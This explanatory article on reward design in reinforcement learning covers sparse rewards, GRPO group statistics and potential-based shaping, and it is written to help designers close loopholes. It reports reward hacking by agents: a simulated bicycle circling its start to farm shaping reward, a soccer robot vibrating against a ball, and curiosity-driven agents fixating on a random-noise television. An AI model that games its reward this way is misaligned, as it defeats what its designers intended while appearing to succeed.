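# Reward design checklist: questions for judging whether a reward expresses intent without loopholes

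## What a reward function says, and the questions to ask of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of some number, called the reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it to train language models. A designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, and training shifts the program's behaviour toward whatever scores higher under that rule, whether or not the designer intended it. Reward design is the work of writing a rule that gives the highest totals to the behaviour the designer wants. It goes wrong in regular enough ways that researchers have drawn up lists of questions to ask about a reward before trusting it.

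### The basic terms

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (the position of the pieces on a board, say, or the angles of a robot's joints) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *trajectory* is one complete run of the agent. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each step or to each complete trajectory.

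The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Many problems discount it: they multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Discounting makes early reward worth more than late reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps in the future adds about 0.35 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task has no natural end. With γ at 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

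Chance also affects the environment and sometimes the policy's choices, so the same policy can produce a good run and then a bad one. Training therefore aims to raise the *expected return*, the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability.

### An ordering of trajectories

A reward function and a discount factor together rank every possible trajectory by its return, the discounted sum of its rewards, with ties allowed. They also rank gambles between trajectories by expected return.

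The sizes of the returns a reward function assigns matter as well as their order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example. A car that drives safely to its destination earns a return of 10, a car that stays parked earns 0, and a car that crashes earns −50. That order is uncontroversial, but a policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. This ranks it above staying parked, although most people would prefer to leave the car parked. Changing the crash return to −100 would keep the three outcomes in the same order but lower the policy's expected return to −1, which ranks it below staying parked.

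Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* uses the same figures to draw a general standard. A reward function is perfectly aligned when it orders outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as the human stakeholder does. Whether a reward is sound therefore depends on whose preferences it is judged against, and it is difficult to decide whose should count. For a self-driving car, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among the stakeholders, and they expect the proper weights for their preferences to differ by region. Their test of a reward's ordering avoids the problem by using only pairs of trajectories whose ranking people agree on.

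### Three rules for one grid

walkinglabs' *Reward Functions*, a chapter of the online course *Hands-on Modern RL* (2026), gives a simple example. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid and should reach the top-right corner, moving one cell at a time. Three designers each write a reward rule. The first rule gives +1 at the goal and nothing else. The second also subtracts 0.01 for every step, while the third gives +1 at the goal and adds 0.02 for every step. The map, states and actions are the same in all three cases.

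Suppose the grid is five cells by five, so the shortest route takes eight moves, and a run stops after 200 moves if the agent has not arrived. The returns below are undiscounted and count the arriving move as an ordinary step.

| Trajectory | Goal only | Goal, −0.01 per step | Goal, +0.02 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 8 moves | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Arrives in 20 moves | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
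| Wanders for 200 moves, never arrives | 0.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 |

Each column ranks the behaviours differently, so adding or subtracting one or two hundredths per step is enough to define a different task. Under the goal-only rule, a quick arrival and a slow one tie, and both beat wandering. The step cost breaks the tie in favour of speed. The step bonus reverses the whole order, because every move now earns reward, whether or not it leads to the goal.

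How well does each column match what people want? Muslimani and colleagues propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) takes up again. Ask people to rank pairs of trajectories. Let P be the number of pairs that the returns put in the same order as people do, and Q the number they put in the opposite order. The score is

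$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

where X counts the pairs that tie only on return and Y the pairs that tie only in people's ranking. It runs from 1 for full agreement to −1 for full reversal. Someone who wants the agent at the goal quickly ranks the three trajectories in the order of the table's rows. Against that ranking the step-cost rule scores 1 and the step-bonus rule −1. The goal-only rule agrees on two pairs and ties the remaining one, for a score of 2/√6, or about 0.82. If nobody cares about speed, it is the goal-only rule that scores 1 and the step-cost rule that drops to 0.82. Either way, a score covers only the pairs that somebody thought to compare.

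Knox suggests another way to see what task a reward sets, which is to describe in words what the return measures. This needs no sample of trajectories. Under the goal-only rule, the return is 1 for arriving and 0 for not arriving, so the expected return is the probability of arriving. With the step cost, it is that probability minus a hundredth of the average number of moves. With the step bonus, it is that probability plus a fiftieth of the average number of moves, and few designers would use that rule after writing this out.

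A reward function is only part of a task description without its discount factor. With γ at 0.95, the goal-only rule starts to favor faster routes, because arriving on the eighth move is worth about 0.70 and arriving on the twentieth about 0.38. If the 200-move limit is removed, even the step-bonus rule ranks the direct route above endless wandering at that discount, 0.83 to 0.40. At 0.99, wandering again ranks higher, 2.00 to 1.09.

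All this assumes that some reward function yields the ordering people want. In reinforcement learning, this assumption is called the reward hypothesis, which holds roughly that maximising a sum of rewards can capture anything people mean by a goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for the standard kind of reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything earlier. They proved that there are tasks no such function can express. One is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

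A smaller case shows why. Imagine two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and an agent that should press red in one room and blue in the other, with either arrangement acceptable. If both arrangements are to earn the highest possible return, red and blue must be equally good choices in each room. But then pressing red in both rooms earns just as much, so the reward cannot rule it out. Such tasks are not rare. When Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments, they found some with no fitting reward in nearly every setting they tried. A designer can often solve the problem by enlarging the state. For example, if the state of the grid includes the agent's last move, the reward can include a penalty for turning.

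### The task and what stands in for it

Abel and colleagues distinguish two questions that designers easily confuse, namely what the task is and which signal conveys it to the learner. The *intended task* is what the designer and the people affected actually want done. A *proxy reward* stands in for the intended task and may differ from it, as when a program earns reward for passing a set of tests but the designer wanted software that works. A *loophole* is a way of gaining high return without doing the intended task, and *reward hacking* is an agent's use of one. Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed objective. Their objection is reasonable, but the term is still in common use.

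Proxy rewards often fail because they reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that learns only from her choice can't tell whether to offer her more vegetables or a healthier ice cream. The paper also constructs a small environment in which, with even a modest reward for the means, the policy that earns the most reward stays at the means and never reaches the end.

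Designers also reward the means to a goal on purpose, for good reason. Rewarding only the goal gives a *sparse reward*, one that arrives only at rare events, usually success, and a learner may explore for a long time before receiving any. So designers add a *shaping reward*, extra reward that guides learning along the way. Abel and colleagues describe these as reward's two roles, defining the task and laying "bread crumbs" toward the solution.

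Knox and colleagues advise reward designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Knox's lecture illustrates the difference with a grid task, where the aim is to reach the goal in the least average time. A reward of −1 per move until arrival expresses exactly that, since the return is the negative of the travel time. A designer trying to help might instead give 0 for a move toward the goal and −1 for any other move. The return then counts moves that are wrong by the designer's own idea of the route. If somebody moves the goal, or the designer misjudged which moves lead to it, the rule penalises good moves.

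Knox observes that most projects combine task reward and shaping in a single function. The lecture's advice is to write the reward that defines the task first, without any guidance, and then, if the learner needs it, to add shaping as a separate function with its own running total. Keeping two totals lets the designer see when the shaped return rises but the task return does not.

### The questions

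Few checklists exist for judging a reward function. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of rewards for self-driving cars, found only one comprehensive framework for validating them, the eight "sanity checks" that Knox and colleagues published in 2021. The walkinglabs chapter has a looser list of six guiding questions for anyone about to write a reward. Three items appear on both lists in different words, which leaves eleven distinct questions.

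| Question | Who asks it |
|---|---|
| Is success too rare for the learner to find? | walkinglabs |
| Do intermediate rewards change the goal? | walkinglabs; Knox and colleagues |
| Can the agent collect reward without doing the task? | walkinglabs; Knox and colleagues |
| Are written rules inadequate, so that the reward must come from people's judgements? | walkinglabs |
| Could hard optimisation separate a learned reward from what people prefer? | walkinglabs |
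| Does the reward rank outcomes as people would? | walkinglabs; Knox and colleagues |
| Does it strike the balance between risk and safety that people would? | Knox and colleagues |
| Does it leave out an outcome that people care about? | Knox and colleagues |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | Knox and colleagues |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error until one learner behaved well? | Knox and colleagues |
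| Has the designer written down the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run? | Knox and colleagues |

The two ranking questions overlap less than they appear to in the table. The walkinglabs question is whether a person would call the task well done when the reward is high, which tests only the top of the ordering. Knox and colleagues compare any two trajectories, good or bad, whose ranking people agree on. Their test is more demanding, and the lower ranks matter because a learner spends much of its training among mediocre and bad trajectories and may never reach the best one.

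For Knox and colleagues, a bad result on shaping, loopholes, ranking or risk identifies a fault in the reward itself, while a bad result in the last four rows of the table is a warning that the designer should look again. The 2024 survey argues that in a domain as complex as driving, nobody can determine by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour.

Neither list has a question about the program that decides whether an attempt has succeeded. This hardly matters on a grid, where the program only has to check whether the agent is in the corner cell. But when the attempt is a piece of software and success is decided by a suite of tests, the tests can pass incorrect software or fail correct software, so they need checking too.

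## Is success too rare for the learner to find?

A reward function can rank every trajectory as people would and still give the agent no way to learn. Reinforcement learning works by comparing runs that earned different returns, so an agent that always fails has nothing to compare. This hardly matters on the five-by-five grid, because an agent moving at random usually reaches the far corner within 200 moves. On a larger or harder map, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal might not earn any reward for millions of moves.

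### Two corridors

Whitehead (1991) worked out how long a Q-learning agent can expect to wait for its first reward. Q-learning stores an estimated return for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. If all the estimates start at zero and the only reward is 1 at the goal, no estimate changes until the agent first reaches the goal, so its search until then is a random walk.

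How long a randomly moving agent takes to reach the goal depends on how far a wrong move sets it back. Suppose the goal is n moves down a corridor, and the agent steps forward or back with equal probability, except at the start, where it can only go forward. Its first advance takes one move. The second takes three on average, because the agent may slip back and have to repeat the first, and the third takes five. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so a goal 20 moves away takes 400 moves on average to reach.

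If every wrong move sends the agent back to the start, it has to make n correct choices in a row, which is like tossing a coin until it shows n heads in a row. If n−1 heads in a row take E tosses on average, n heads take 2(E+1), because the next toss comes up tails half the time and restarts the count. The agent therefore needs 2ⁿ⁺¹−2 moves on average, or about 2.1 million for n = 20.

Both corridors have the same reward and the same distance to the goal, so nobody could tell from the reward function alone that one task is easy and the other nearly hopeless.

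Whitehead's theorem covers a wider, though still idealised, class of environments. Suppose that more than half of the random moves that change the distance to the goal increase it. The expected search time then grows exponentially with the environment's depth, which is the greatest distance from the goal. If 55% of these moves lead away from the goal, ten more steps of depth multiply Whitehead's lower bound on search time by about seven. Many real tasks are probably like this. Whitehead's example is a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random.

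Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a small change to the problem's setup removes the exponential growth. One such change is to give a reward of −1 for every action. The agent's estimate for each action it tries then drops below zero, so the untried actions look best and the agent works through them systematically. Starting all the estimates at an optimistic value has a similar effect without changing the reward.

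With the −1 penalty, the worst case grows only as the cube of the number of states. For the 21 states of the unforgiving corridor, that is 9,261, up to a constant factor, compared with 2.1 million without it. A second paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), proved that no method that starts without knowledge of what its actions do can improve on cubic growth in every environment.

### When there are too many states to try

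A cubic bound helps only when the number of states is manageable. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues show this with a task in which the agent sees a row of n bits, flips one per step, and has n steps to match a target row. The reward is −1 per step until the rows match. The same penalty worked in the small environments, but n bits have 2ⁿ arrangements, and a standard neural-network version of Q-learning solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 arrangements. They argue that a bonus for visiting new states would not help, because the agent already sees plenty of different states and there are too many to explore.

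The remedy was to relabel failures. A run that aimed at one row of bits but ended at another still shows how to reach the second row. The learner therefore stores the run twice, once with the original target and once with the row it reached, and computes the reward for each. With relabelling, the same learner solved the task for rows of up to 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ arrangements. On three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it), the learner solved none without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it.

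The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge poses the same problem, since points may arrive only once in tens of minutes of play. Researchers tried curiosity bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching situations that its model predicts badly. According to walkinglabs, a 2018 comparison by Burda and colleagues found that these bonuses could lead an agent to the game's rare points. But the bonuses also create a loophole, because an agent can ignore the game and keep collecting them by watching a television that shows random frames, which are never predictable.

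### Counting successes before training

A designer can measure how rare success is before training by running the untrained policy N times and counting the successes. If there are none, the true success rate p may still be above zero. The chance of N failures in a row is (1−p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So after N runs with no success, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, which is one in a thousand for 3,000 runs.

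A few failed attempts don't show that success is too rare for the learner to find. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model failed all eight of its attempts on 823 of 5,584 mathematics problems. Eight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31% (the 3/N rule is only a rough approximation for so few attempts). *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the same point with a problem that the model solves 5% of the time. Eight attempts at that problem will all fail about two-thirds of the time, but 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success.

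In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a small model failed all 64 attempts on each of 147 competition problems, out of 2,000. According to the paper, such problems are likely to produce only failures at almost every training step. But 64 failures on any single problem don't establish this, because they are also consistent with a success rate of 4.6%, at which about three in ten groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

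A count of zero may also come from a fault in the set-up. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, describes a first run on a simple arithmetic puzzle in which a length limit cut off every answer. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) reduced the cut-offs to about 3%, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3. When the reward is flat, Verma recommends three checks before changing the learning algorithm: that attempts finish, that the scoring program finds the answer in the output, and that attempts at the same problem differ in score.

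To find how many early successes are enough, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often an untrained robot controller hit its target by chance in 20,000 steps. In simulation, with 30 runs per setting, more early hits were associated with better learning. They chose ten hits as sufficient, then tested four real robots that each had to find a target using a camera. With suitable time limits, all four averaged more than ten hits and learned the task after one to four and a half hours of robot experience.

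The threshold of ten depends on the learner's memory size and batch size. Their learner stored the last 100,000 steps and learned from batches of 256. Ten arrivals at the goal per 20,000 steps meant about 50 in a full memory, so roughly one batch in eight included an arrival.

Vasan and colleagues also found that the time limit on an attempt changes how many times the agent reaches the goal. A restart helps an agent that has wandered into a useless region but hurts one that was about to succeed. One robot arm reached the goal about 13 times with limits of 3 and 6 seconds, and fewer than 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. They advise designers to tune the limit like any other training setting. In their set-up, changing the limit does not change the task, because the −1 per step keeps accumulating through restarts until the robot reaches the goal.

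### Groups of answers

Developers of language models often use a method called GRPO, which makes the need for varied results explicit. For each problem the model writes a group of G answers, and a program scores each answer 1 or 0. The method then compares each score rᵢ with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A, called the *advantage*, more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all the answers in a group fail, or all succeed, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the computing time used on that group.

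If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G answers fail with probability (1−p)ᴳ and all succeed with probability pᴳ. The share of groups that can teach something is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
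| 0.95 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |

Larger groups help, but at a success rate of one in a thousand, even a group of 64 answers is useless 94% of the time. The formula applies to each problem separately, so an average over problems can be very misleading. For example, if the model always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 50%, but every group is useless. Verma therefore recommends logging all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because all-right groups call for harder problems and all-wrong groups call for easier ones.

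All-wrong groups are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used set of about 17,000, and it failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems. In Verma's first serious run, the model earned no points in 156 training steps. Verma now commits before launch to changing the task if the first attempts produce no reward and no mixed groups.

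The rule can mislead in the middle of a run, though. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

### Remedies that leave the reward alone

Skipping problems that produce no mixed groups takes the least computing time, but it gives up on the hard problems. The remedies below are meant to produce a first success on those problems. None of them changes what earns reward, so the designer has no new rule to check for loopholes.

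**Easier problems.** Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small language model to find a path in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, even after training with four different methods, including some meant to give credit for good intermediate steps or to encourage varied answers. When they filled half the training set with graphs of five branches of five nodes each, the model eventually learned to solve the large graphs too, using ordinary training.

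On easier graphs with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop. On easier graphs with branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither habit helped on the large graphs. Mixing all the sizes worked, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty.

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result on competition mathematics. Adding 256 easier problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained only on those. They attribute this to training favouring problems on which the model already earns reward, at the expense of the rest.

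Easier problems seem to help when solving them exercises the skill that the hard problem needs, which may explain why the two findings differ. The same procedure solves every star graph, whereas competition problems may have little in common. Qu and colleagues' experiment with two problems fits this explanation. An unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one, and a closely related one interfered less, though training on the hard problem alone was still faster.

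**Easier starts and hints.** Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of their pick-and-place runs with the box already in the gripper, because at first they could not train the task otherwise. They later found that placing some of the targets on the table was enough. The equivalent for a language model is to supply the opening of a correct solution. Qu and colleagues did this on hard problems, giving the model a short extract from a human solution and telling it to build on that. They also mixed in the same problems without hints, and what the model learned with hints carried over to these versions. On hard training problems, their method solved 10% more than standard training, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

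**Demonstrations.** Whitehead had proposed letting a learner watch other agents, and researchers have returned to the idea for problems that a model cannot solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sampled each problem 256 times to find the limit of the model's ability. They then trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit and returned to ordinary reinforcement learning, repeating the cycle three times. The share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

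Demonstrations have to suit the learner. Qu and colleagues report that training a model to copy human-written solutions tends to limit what later reinforcement learning can add, so they use such solutions only as hints. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) instead interleaves the model's own reasoning with the expert's solution and trains on the result.

**Relabelling** works where a failed run has achieved some other goal that the designer could have set. If a robot pushes a box to the wrong place, that place could have been the target. Relabelling is less useful for proofs, because a wrong proof rarely proves anything worth setting as a goal. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, added relabelling to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that combines search with learning. They found that sparse reward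 remained a problem with too few relabelled samples, and that too many made the learner unstable.

### Remedies that alter the reward

The alternative is to reward something other than success. Methods include shaping rewards, curiosity bonuses, and softening a penalty so that it doesn't discourage exploration. For language models, the usual method is partial credit, which gives wrong answers different scores so that a group with no correct answers still provides a comparison. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) awards partial credit using a reference trajectory for each task. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, grades failures by severity. It also tests three special treatments for groups with no advantage, but its main recipe keeps the ordinary group average with graded failures.

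More frequent reward does not guarantee more learning. Some of the methods that failed for Prakash and Buvanesh score each step by how much it raises the chance of success, so every step scores zero when no attempt succeeds. Estimating that chance with a stronger model made about half of the step scores non-zero, but the trained model still solved nothing and often produced repeated characters. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for unpredictable word choice, but it made the model's output increasingly random without making more of the hard problems solvable.

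In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a second model scored the steps of each solution without seeing the correct answer. A nearly correct attempt could therefore score higher than a hopeless one. On the full training set, training on these scores worked about as well as training on the answer key. It did worse than the answer key on the 1,758 problems that the model being trained solved at most three times in eight, where partial credit should have helped most.

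Vasan and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to reach a target using either a reward for closeness to the target or a reward of −1 per step. The arms learned faster with the closeness reward, but after training, those that had learned with −1 per step reached the target two to three times as quickly. Verma recommends partial credit when every group fails, but warns that a reward with more possible values also gives a model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right.

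## Do intermediate rewards change the goal?

Partial credit, rewards for getting closer to the goal, and curiosity bonuses help an agent that would otherwise receive no reward. But they are added to the task reward, and training increases the total regardless of which part grows. If an agent can earn more from these intermediate rewards than from reaching the goal, the policy with the highest return may never reach it.

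### A bicycle and a ball

In the late 1990s two researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, starting with balance. Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that the agent observed how far the bicycle leaned, how the lean was changing and how the handlebars were moving. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only reward was a penalty for falling over. In one run, none of the first 151 attempts covered more than 7 metres. On average the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

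In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then added a destination, which was 1,000 metres away according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). They rewarded the agent for driving towards the destination but did not punish the agent for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function," they wrote, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

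Simplified arithmetic shows why circling can earn more than riding to the goal. Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A lap with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then takes it the same distance back, so each lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps the agent has earned more than the 1,000 points it would get for riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling.

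*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, describes a similar case in which a soccer robot received a shaping reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. The list credits the story to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). This is weaker evidence than the bicycle case, because the list gives it only one line and is not always accurate. Its bicycle entry, for example, has the bicycle circling the goal instead of the start.

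Designers can reward contact with the ball without this result. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) bred a team of programs for RoboCup, a simulated soccer competition. They expected rewarding goals alone to fail because "scoring even once is a needle in a haystack search problem." So they also gave credit for approaching the ball and kicking it, but they scaled each item to outweigh all the lesser items together, so the credit for kicking hardly mattered once a team could score goals. Kicking could improve a team's score by at most a hundredth of a point, while a goal was worth one point and a win was worth 30 points more than a loss. Perfect kicking could make up for at most one extra loss in 3,000 games.

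### Charging for retreat

A more general repair is to charge the agent for moving away exactly what it earned for moving closer. Ng and colleagues worked out the general form. Attach a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to every state s. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the shaping reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, whatever potential the designer chooses.

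The proof is short. Along a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets, which leaves only the two ends:

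$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first term disappears if the potential is zero wherever a run ends. If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the term towards zero as long as the potential is bounded. In both cases, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and does not change how they rank. Klassen points out that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as the best one, which matters because few learners find the best.

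In the earlier five-by-five grid, the agent gets +1 at the goal, with no discounting and a limit of 200 moves. One designer adds 0.1 for each step closer to the goal. Another uses a potential of −0.1 times the number of moves still needed, which is −0.8 at the start and 0 at the goal. Except at the end of a run, the second rule gives +0.1 for a step closer and −0.1 for a step away.

| Trajectory | Goal only | Plus 0.1 per step closer | Plus potential-based shaping |
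|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 8 moves | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Arrives in 20 moves | 1.00 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Paces back and forth for 200 moves | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.80 |

The simple bonus reverses the order because a detour gives the agent more chances to step closer to the goal. Under the potential-based rule, every return is exactly 0.80 higher than under the goal-only rule. The pacing agent also gets the extra 0.80 because the potential rises to zero when the run ends, wherever the agent is standing.

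Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Suppose a bonus adds 0.3 more along one route between two places than along another. If the second route is really better by 0.2, the bonus will make the agent favor the first.

Some shaping rewards that aren't potential-based are also harmless. For example, a bonus for each step closer does no harm in a corridor where the agent can't turn back. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, and these vary by task. The potential-based form is useful because the designer can rely on it without knowing the environment.

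Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also safe. Knox notes that adding a constant to the reward at every step is safe only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. On the grid, adding 0.02 per step made wandering the best policy.

### Where the guarantee fails

The cancellation depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code, such as the potential at the end of a run. Suppose the grid has a trapdoor one move from the goal, where the potential is −0.1, and falling through it ends the run with a reward of −0.5. If the designer leaves that potential in place when the run ends, an agent that falls in has gained 0.7 of shaping since the start, so its return is +0.2. An agent that paces near the start until time runs out, and also keeps its potential, gets 0. Shaping has given falling in a higher return than staying out. If the potential is set to zero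 at both endings, the returns are 0.3 for falling in and 0.8 for pacing, which is the right order.

Without discounting, the terminal states can have any potential as long as they all have the same one, since only differences in potential matter. With discounting, that potential must be zero, because a nonzero value would affect the return more in a short episode than in a long one.

If a time limit is part of the task, the run ends there and the potential should be zero. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the task would have continued, so Knox recommends adding the learner's estimate of the remaining return from the final state. This keeps the learner from treating the cutoff as the end of the task.

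The shaping reward F also has to use the same discount factor, γ, that the learner uses to add up its rewards. Knox distinguishes the problem's own discount from the often lower one that an algorithm uses for stability, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the learner discounts by 0.95 with no time limit, and the potential is 0.2 for each move closer to the goal than the start, except at the goal itself, where it is zero. One move from the goal, the potential is 1.4, so finishing from there earns 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. If the designer leaves γ out of F, pacing forever between that cell and the one behind it earns about −0.10, so the agent does better by never finishing. With γ included, pacing forever earns −1.4, and finishing is better by exactly the 1 point that the goal is worth.

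Comparisons between runs also need a common start. Muslimani and colleagues proved, for tasks without a fixed end, that potential-based shaping preserves the ordering of all gambles between trajectories if and only if those gambles share the same distribution of starting states. This result covers bad and mediocre behaviour as well as the best policy. Different starting points don't affect the agent, which doesn't choose where to start, but they can mislead a person comparing logged returns. With the last potential and no discounting, a run that starts in the far corner and fails has a shaped return of 0, which is higher than the −0.4 for a run that starts beside the goal and succeeds.

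### A head start for the learner

Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, but it can still help by changing what the agent learns early on. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with its estimates for each state raised by that state's potential. Given the same experience, they make the same updates throughout learning.

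To see why, write Q for the first agent's estimates, so that the second agent's are Q + Φ. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, each agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of its error. The second agent's error is

$$r + \gamma[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')] - [Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)]$$

Moving the potentials to the front gives r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus the usual difference in Q, which is the first agent's error with its shaping reward. The potential also adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so the two agents behave identically under most common rules for choosing actions. This kind of shaping is therefore a first guess about which states are good, which experience corrects if it is wrong.

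The best potential would be the highest expected return the agent could achieve from each state, which the designer can try to estimate. Klassen describes one of Ng and colleagues' test grids, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each move therefore makes about 0.8 cells of progress, so they set the potential to the distance to the goal divided by −0.8, which is −12.5 at ten cells away. For a grid with four flags to collect in order before the goal, they estimated the total travel time and multiplied it by the share of the five stages remaining.

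A good guess is harder to make on a complicated robot, and the benefit may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, so they needed less tuning.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best policy. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Keeping Your Distance* that rewarding closeness to a goal often leaves a learner stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. An agent may get stuck against a wall between it and the goal because every route around the wall first leads away from the goal. Penalizing moves away from the goal can't fix this. Instead, they compare pairs of attempts and add a reward that encourages the two to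 explore different places, so that the agent doesn't settle at the wall.

### Outcomes, not methods

The standard textbooks advise against rewarding intermediate steps. Knox cites Russell and Norvig's rule that designers should base performance measures on the result they want, not on their own ideas about how to get it. Sutton and Barto agree, noting that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. They suggest putting knowledge about good play into the learner's initial policy or initial value estimates instead. Wiewiora showed that, for a table-based learner, setting the initial value estimates is equivalent to potential-based shaping, so the textbook advice conflicts less with the shaping theorem than it appears to.

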